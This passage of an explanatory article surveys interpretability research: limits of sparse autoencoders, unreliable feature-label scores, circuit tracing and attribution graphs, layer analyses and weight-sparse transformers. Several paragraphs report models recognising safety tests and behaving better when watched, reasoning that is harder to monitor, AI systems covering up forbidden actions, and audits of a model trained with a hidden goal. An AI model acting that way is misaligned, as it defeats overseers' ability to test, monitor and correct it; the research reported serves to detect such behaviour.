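If a dictionary captured everything in a model's activations, researchers could replace them with versions rebuilt from the dictionary without changing the model's output. In the one-layer model, the rebuilt activations kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. With rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

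The sparsity penalty removes meaningless combinations, but it also causes some of this error. Suppose a feature has a true value of a and is estimated as f. With a penalty of strength λ, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks strong signals and deletes weak ones. If λ is 0.2, a feature with a true value of 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature with a true value of 0.1 comes out as 0.

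The dictionary is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Adding features helps less than one might expect, because many go unused. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a test on ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

It is hard to say how much error would be acceptable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 reducing it, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they could not infer from a lower error what the autoencoders can do. A missing 35% might be noise, or it might include what an investigator is looking for.

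### Splitting and absorption

Besides adding new concepts, a larger dictionary can split an old one into several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded to digits, to letters, and to base64 that encoded readable text. Splitting is harmless if the narrower features together still cover the broad concept, but it means that the number of features depends partly on the dictionary's size.

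Absorption is a more serious problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using features for the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", which had its own feature.

The sparsity penalty can produce this gap. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The word "short" involves both, so describing them separately takes two features at a value of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single dictionary entry pointing halfway between the two directions, at a value of 1.41, gives an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore moves the "S" information into the "short" feature and switches off the general "starts with S" feature for that word.

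The general feature for words starting with S still looks correct to anyone who reads only the texts that activate it, since they all contain such words. Finding the exceptions requires checking for words that start with S but don't activate the feature. A feature for deceptive statements could have similar gaps, and nobody has a complete list of deceptive statements to check it against.

### Is there one right dictionary?

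A method that finds a model's real parts should find the same ones whatever random numbers the autoencoder's training starts from. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They changed only the random seed, which sets those numbers, and matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

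The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a model uses far more features than the dictionary can hold, different runs can pick different subsets of real features. For example, a dictionary with room for three of five equally useful features could be filled in ten ways. But the runs could also be dividing the same information in different ways, as with base64. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. They also found that autoencoders with the penalty described above were more consistent across runs than a newer type that reconstructs activations better.

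Some features span more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. When they moved a model's representation of a day to a different point on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly. Counting forward one day amounts to a rotation of about 51 degrees. A sparse autoencoder can only describe the circle as a handful of separate directions. It might have one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday, without showing that Tuesday follows Monday. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the circles, but they had to group related features and examine the groups.

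These results bear on an assumption behind this research, which Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind named the strong feature hypothesis in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). The weak version of the hypothesis, which the evidence supports well, is that networks represent many features as directions in their activations. The strong version is that the activations consist of nothing else, so a complete list of directions would fully describe what a network represents. Smith objects that a system can behave as though it had a concept without storing that concept anywhere. He uses Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code specifies this. Even a complete dictionary of the program's variables would have no entry for the habit.

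Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description. Still, similar features in different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond one network. Splitting, absorption and the seed results have since made it harder to defend the claim that models are really composed of features.

### Simple methods often do better

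An imperfect dictionary could still be useful, and in 2025 several groups compared dictionaries with much simpler tools, usually linear probes.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features with classifiers trained on the model's raw activations, using 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which clean features should help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoder's features did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

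*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to make the model write about a concept. It used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.70. Difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, scored 0.94. In steering, the features scored about 0.17 out of 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

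Wu and colleagues chose the features for detecting concepts by their automatic labels. When they instead used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.70 to about 0.92. The dictionary therefore often had a reasonable feature, and much of the failure came from not finding it.

A Google DeepMind team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than a linear probe, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. They tested this by detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect, and the classifiers built from features did worse. The team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

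For concepts that people can already label, dictionary features usually haven't outperformed probes trained on the activations. A general reason to expect this is that the encoder computes its features from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack, and they lose whatever the reconstruction misses. A probe can use all the information in the activations, so the dictionary could only outperform it by organising that information better.

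### How far can the labels be trusted?

A dictionary of millions of features needs labels to be useful, and language models write nearly all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the early labels disappointed people. For example, a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

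Researchers usually check a label by giving it to a second language model and scoring its predictions, as OpenAI did with neurons in 2023. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether these scores measure the features or the procedure. They took roughly 250 active features per experiment from autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and used four common scores:

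- simulation, in which the scoring model predicts the feature's activation on every token;
- detection, in which it picks out the passages that activate the feature;
- fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature;
- purity, which measures whether the strongest activations all fit the label.

They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean the change made no difference, and a share near 0 would mean a feature's score in one run is almost no help in predicting its score in the next. The estimates can fall slightly below zero. The estimates for Apertus-8B, the larger model, were as follows.

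| What van der Ben and colleagues changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a feature's label barely affects its score, except with fuzzing. Drawing a new random set of examples from the same texts has a very large effect, although it should have none. Two random lists of ten features out of 250 would share 0.4 features on average. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw and the ten best in another shared about that many, or fewer. Someone who picked the ten best-labelled features to monitor would mostly have picked features that scored well by chance in that draw.

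The choice of autoencoder mattered much less. It explained at most 11% of the variation in any score. That maximum was for detection on Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts explained 50%. Papers that claim a better autoencoder based on these scores may therefore be reporting a difference in procedure.

The study compared only three autoencoders per model. A feature's correct score might also differ between texts if the feature responds to something common in computer code but rare in Wikipedia, though this can't explain the disagreement between two similar collections of web text. And if most features were about equally easy to describe, even modest noise would make the shares in the table low. The averages were fairly stable, with mean detection scores for Pythia-160M between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. But the scores are a poor guide to individual features, which someone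 explaining a particular output needs to understand.

### What the features are still good for

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for the method. A probe has to be trained on examples of a concept that a researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for, and an investigator can then check whether each one is real. On this view, sparse autoencoders have done worse than simple baselines because researchers used them to act on known concepts, a task they are not suited to. Nanda and colleagues also accept that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery.

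*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) gives some evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders are useful. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. They could also search the training data, however, so the result does not show how much the features contributed.

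A single feature can have a large effect on a model's answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a short study of multiple-choice questions on which Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to refuse harmful material interfered with its answers. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

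Newer autoencoders fix some of these faults. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and drop the penalty, so they no longer shrink the values. Matryoshka autoencoders train small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations without the rest. A general feature such as "starts with S" must therefore work even in a small dictionary that has no feature for "short", which reduces absorption. Neither change reduces the days of the week to a single direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described another variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

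*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the numbered dictionary with written descriptions. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, trains both to make the rebuilt vector more accurate. Prose can express an ordering or a relation that a list of active features cannot. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model represented itself as being in a test but did not say so in its output. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the method did better than those without it.

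These descriptions are easy to read, but they can be wrong. Training explicitly rewards a description only for allowing the second copy to rebuild the vector, not for being true. A fluent but wrong description is also much harder to spot than a feature that activates on a jumble of texts, so it is essential to check the descriptions with other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their main cases, and they report that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on.

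Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if every feature in the dictionary were correct, the features' directions would still overlap in the residual stream, creating connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A list of a model's connections would therefore include many that play no useful part.

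### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in December 2025 that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda and colleagues now favour what they call pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem and measures progress on a task with a clear result. They think they would have learned faster about sparse autoencoders if they had done this from the start, instead of trying to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

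Their prime example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, which did not require a full account of the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, according to the summary of his talk.

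Nanda and colleagues say that more time and investment might still achieve the older goal, and they do not call it useless. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". One reader replied to the team's post that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to try. Cammarata, who has a different objection, thinks that the field spent its effort on increasingly elaborate reconstructions and usually ignored the original network.

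Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priorities away from its long-term plan of breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail.

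Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the computation appears in the text, people who want to catch misbehaviour will need to inspect the activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's team has spent a growing share of its time investigating why. Investigators who need to explain a recent incident cannot wait for a complete dictionary of the model.

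## Why does following the layers not give a step-by-step account?

Explaining a model's output requires identifying its features and showing how they work together. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, but each layer receives the sum of what all the earlier layers produced, and it may use only a small part of that sum. Following the layers in order therefore does not give a step-by-step account, because a layer may not build on the work of the layer just before it.

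### One order of layers, many routes

The attention part and the feedforward part of a layer both add to the residual stream, so each can count as a block of its own. If xₗ is the vector that reaches block l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what the block computes from it, then the next block receives

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

After two blocks, the stream contains

x₂ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₀ + f₀(x₀))

The second block reads the original input together with the first block's output, so information can take four routes to the end: through both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, or through neither. Each extra block doubles the number of routes, so L blocks give 2^L. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) pointed this out for image networks. The larger gpt-oss model, which has 36 layers of two blocks each, has about 4.7 × 10²¹ routes.

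Only one route through the 64 blocks visits all of them, as on an assembly line. For networks of this kind, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives the number of routes that visit exactly k of n blocks as n!/(k!(n − k)!). By this formula, about 97% of the routes visit between 24 and 40 blocks.

A researcher can't list what each route contributes and add up the results, because the blocks are not linear. Suppose the second block subtracts 1 from its input and turns negative results into zero. If the original input supplies 0.8 and the first block supplies another 0.8, the second block's output is 0.6. Either input alone would have produced nothing, so the 0.6 depends on both routes together. A transformer also has more routes than the formula includes, because attention brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens.

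Most of the routes may hardly matter. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes an argument that relatively short routes dominate the training signal in such networks. Anyone explaining a particular output still has to find the few routes that matter for it.

### Reading the prediction early

Since every block writes to the same stream, researchers can try to read the stream before the model has finished. The logit lens converts the vector after a middle layer into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this after every layer gives a series of provisional predictions, which looks like a step-by-step account.

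Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens to several families of small language models. In roughly the first half of each model, the readings got little closer to the final prediction. But other studies they cite found that models build useful features in those layers. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents "Austin" in the same direction as the last layer. If the middle layer uses a different direction, which a later layer then converts, the lens will show an unrelated word even though the information is already there.

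*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the tuned lens to correct for this. The lens adds a small translation step for each layer, trained to bring that layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The readings usually make more sense, but the translation step can also do some of the computation that the model itself would do in later layers.

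Suppose a middle layer holds the features "Texas" and "capital", and the model has not yet combined them. A tuned lens could learn to add 2 to the scores of "Austin" and "Houston" when "Texas" is present, and 2 to the scores of "Austin" and "Sacramento" when "capital" is present. "Austin" would then score 4 and the other two cities 2 each. If these were the only candidates, the softmax function would give "Austin" a probability of 79%. A reader might conclude that the model had already found the answer, when the lens had combined the two features itself. Like a probe, the tuned lens shows what can be worked out from the activations, which may be more than the model has worked out by that layer.

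### Removing and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers or removed one layer at a time in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, without retraining them. They report that the altered models kept between 72% and 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy, whereas swapping two stations on an assembly line would usually ruin the product. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one.

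The first layer was an exception because removing or moving it ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was just as harmful. The tuned lens researchers ran a similar deletion test and also found that only the first layer was crucial.

This is partly because removing a block destroys only half of the routes, and the other half still work. Image networks without a residual stream, in which each layer sees only the previous layer's output, fail when a layer is removed. Later components can also partly compensate for a missing one.

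Lad and colleagues propose that layers have different functions and fall into four stages. The earliest layers join pieces of words into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the text. From about halfway, many components contribute to a combined prediction of the next token, and the last layers sharpen that prediction by removing what the model no longer needs. The boundaries are fuzzy, two stages can happen at once, and some kinds of token may go through the stages differently. So it may be true on average that layer 10 mostly builds features, but that isn't a step in the explanation of one output.

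An average score can also hide what a layer does. Most words in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so removing a layer that mattered only for arithmetic could have little effect on the overall score. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) mentions earlier research in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its score on a broad knowledge test but made it worse at mathematics.

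For this reason, Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with maths problems and recorded the largest effect rather than the average. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it mattered just as much for the current prediction. Skipping a second-half layer also had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from some layers at the very top. They infer that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities, in layers that work largely independently.

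They also expected harder problems to use more layers, because a transformer can only combine two intermediate results in a layer after both. But they found no sign that the depth of the computation depended on how difficult a maths problem was, or on how many facts a question required the model to chain together. When they matched the layers of a shallow model with those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

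Most of these measurements come from just ten grade-school maths problems, and Csordás and colleagues say that the results for two-step factual questions are less clear. Their method also found a few pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer builds directly on the earlier one. A model could make mostly small, independent adjustments and still use a short chain of steps to answer a particular question.

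### Building a more readable replacement

To find such chains, researchers at Anthropic developed a method that follows connections between features, whichever layers they are in (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes the input to a feedforward block and predicts the block's output using only a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feedforward block and all later ones.

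Swapping the original feedforward blocks for these features produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that Anthropic studied most closely. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's transcoder.

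Errors in one layer feed into the next, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for every prompt. They add whatever the transcoder missed back into each block's output as error nodes, which affect later computation but are unexplained. They also freeze the attention, so that each head takes information from the same tokens, in the same proportions, as it did when the original model processed the prompt. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original.

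The researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of each connection is the earlier node's activation multiplied by a weight. Freezing the attention and some scaling factors makes the total input to a feature equal to the sum of its incoming connection strengths. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, "say a capital" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total input is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.6, and "Texas" supplies about 58% of it.

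A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the nodes that influence the output most, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

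### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the method to study how Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku seems to work out the state and use a shortcut at the same time. The graph contains the route through "Texas" that Amodei described, plus a group of features that promotes naming a capital. It also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

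The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made Haiku name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, despite the shortcut.

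The researchers found several routes like this for almost every prompt they examined, some cooperating and others competing. For the sum 36 + 59, one group of features in Haiku estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9. An account that put the two calculations in order would be wrong, because they run in parallel.

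Some steps do have to come in order, as Ameisen and colleagues argue. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four digits, their two totals add up to the same amount as the first two, so the feature must also be active for at least one of them. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. The model needs intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and the graphs contain them.

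The important step may also happen at an earlier token. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Altering them there changed the last word of the couplet, but altering them at any other token had no effect. Someone who followed every layer at the final word would have missed the step that selected the rhyme. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the features.

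### What the graphs leave out

These examples are among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

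Error nodes sometimes make it impossible to trace why a model behaved as it did. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitalization, Haiku refused. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes.

Freezing the attention also means that the graph can't show why the model attended to particular tokens. When Haiku was asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answered B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on text following "(B)", but it doesn't show why the model attended to option B, which is the only interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

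The graphs also look simpler than the model. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and in one example paths averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But if the model does pass the signal from layer to layer, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

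A graph is more trustworthy about a feature's next effect than about a long chain of effects. When the researchers changed a feature in both the repaired replacement and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in broadly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For their main examples, they usually confirmed the predicted effects in the original model, although these tests changed whole groups of features at once and checked only the direction of the result.

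Anthropic released a version of the method for open-weights models in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as partially revealing a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, addresses the attention problem directly with ACC++, a method that looks for the small parts of the stream that cause a head to attend to one token from another. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and replaces no part of it, so it avoids the errors that a transcoder introduces.

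### The search for the smallest circuit

Another approach is to look for a circuit, the smallest set of the model's own components that can do a task. The larger gpt-oss model has 2,304 attention heads. Each can be in the circuit or out of it, which gives 2^2304 possible circuits, a 694-digit number that is too large for anyone to test them all.

Removing components one at a time, and keeping each deletion that does no harm, is much faster but can give the wrong answer, because the result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose head A can do a task alone, and heads B and C can also do it, but only together. If the program removes A first, B and C still do the task, so the deletion is kept. The program then can't remove B or C without breaking the task, so it reports a circuit of two heads. If it had started with B, it would have found the smaller circuit, A alone.

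In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the general problem are intractable even for simple feedforward networks. Unless a widely held belief about computation is false, the time needed in the worst case grows too fast with the size of the network for any practical method to guarantee the right answer. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always help. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for automated methods that can still offer provable guarantees.

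A worst-case proof means that researchers usually have to rely on shortcuts, but it does not show that the networks people actually train are hard to search. Route planners often find good routes even though their problems are also intractable in the worst case. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, criticizes earlier automated methods for using either inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. Its own method gives every connection an adjustable switch and uses gradients to learn which switches to turn off. This is much easier to scale, but the learned set of switches is not necessarily the smallest one.

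### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which have the simple circuit for closing quotation marks, are the best evidence that circuits don't have to be so tangled. After each training step, a program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from only a few channels of the residual stream, which limits how many concepts it can mix together.

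*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that predicts text about equally well. On 20 simple Python tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Its complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. This circuit gives a step-by-step account, but its steps don't correspond to the model's successive layers. One step happens in the first layer and the other in layer 10 (counting from zero), and the residual stream carries the information past the nine layers in between.

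Such an account of a second circuit let researchers predict a kind of failure in the full model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so the model wrongly closes only one. The researchers then found this kind of failure in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

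The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and supporting components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. In more complex circuits, concepts are still somewhat spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

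Sparse models are easier to read, but they also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but so far only at a small scale.

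A possible way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. In one early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of explaining everything a large model does.

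*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of dense models. The dense models it compared included Pythia-70m, which is small: DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 20,000 times as many parameters.

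## Why do many explanations show correlation and not cause?

Circuits and attribution graphs are attempts to find what caused an output, while many simpler methods show only what tends to accompany it. This is one way AI can confuse correlation with causation, but people who make that complaint are often talking about what the model learned rather than how it is explained.

### Two different complaints

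A model may have learned associations in its data instead of causes in the world. *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes how models become accurate by relying on shortcut correlations, which hold in the training data but can fail elsewhere. For example, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that the networks could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital was a useful clue to the diagnosis, but this clue would not help at a new hospital.

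An explanation of such a network can still be correct. The network could have predicted pneumonia because it recognised the hospital, even though the hospital did not cause the pneumonia.

An explanation can mistake correlation for cause however good the model is, and this mistake makes models hard to interpret. For example, a network that reads chest X-rays might respond only to signs of disease in the lungs, but its activations might still contain traces of which hospital took the image, since X-ray machines differ. A researcher who found those traces and concluded that the network relied on them would be wrong, because they accompany the prediction without causing it.

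### A probe that reads punctuation

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read sentiment from a language model's activations, using 1,000 film reviews. An exclamation mark appears in 450 of the 500 positive reviews but only 50 of the 500 negative ones. A probe that detects only the exclamation mark will label 450 reviews of each kind correctly and score 90%.

The researcher can show that this probe detects exclamation marks instead of sentiment by testing it on a second set of reviews, in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews contain an exclamation mark. The probe's score falls to 50%, no better than guessing. A probe that detected sentiment might also have scored 90% on the first set, but it would score about the same on the second.

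Even that better probe would not show what the model uses. The model might represent a review's sentiment and then ignore it, for example when the user has only asked how many words the review contains. Exclamation marks are also easy to balance once the researcher has thought of them, but positive and negative reviews differ in length, vocabulary and the films they discuss too, and no researcher can balance every difference.

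### Heat maps of a broken network

Researchers have found this kind of problem in several popular methods. Saliency maps, for example, are attributions for images, usually drawn as heat maps that highlight the pixels that mattered most. They often look convincing because they light up the object the network named.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network they are meant to explain. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. That network is useless on new images, so if a map explains what a network has learned, it should look different for this network than for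 one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which is like the plain gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without any training.

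Other methods gave mixed results, including a common one that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.2. The scores are 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.2. In a random network the gradients might be −0.7, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.9, which gives scores of 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.9. The signs are reversed, so the pixel that counts for the prediction in one map counts against it in the other. But both maps highlight the last two pixels, because the first two are black and always score 0. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the shape of a bird in maps like these after randomising several blocks of the network.

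*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as a causal experiment and argues that other factors can confound it. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient in a modified version of the test, on tasks designed to account for these factors. If a picture contains a single bird against an empty sky, two very different networks may both have to rely on the bird. Similar maps are therefore weaker evidence against a method than they seem, though they are not evidence for it either.

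### Attention weights as reasons

The words with the highest attention weights may not be the model's reasons, although they are easy to read that way because the network already computes a weight for every word.

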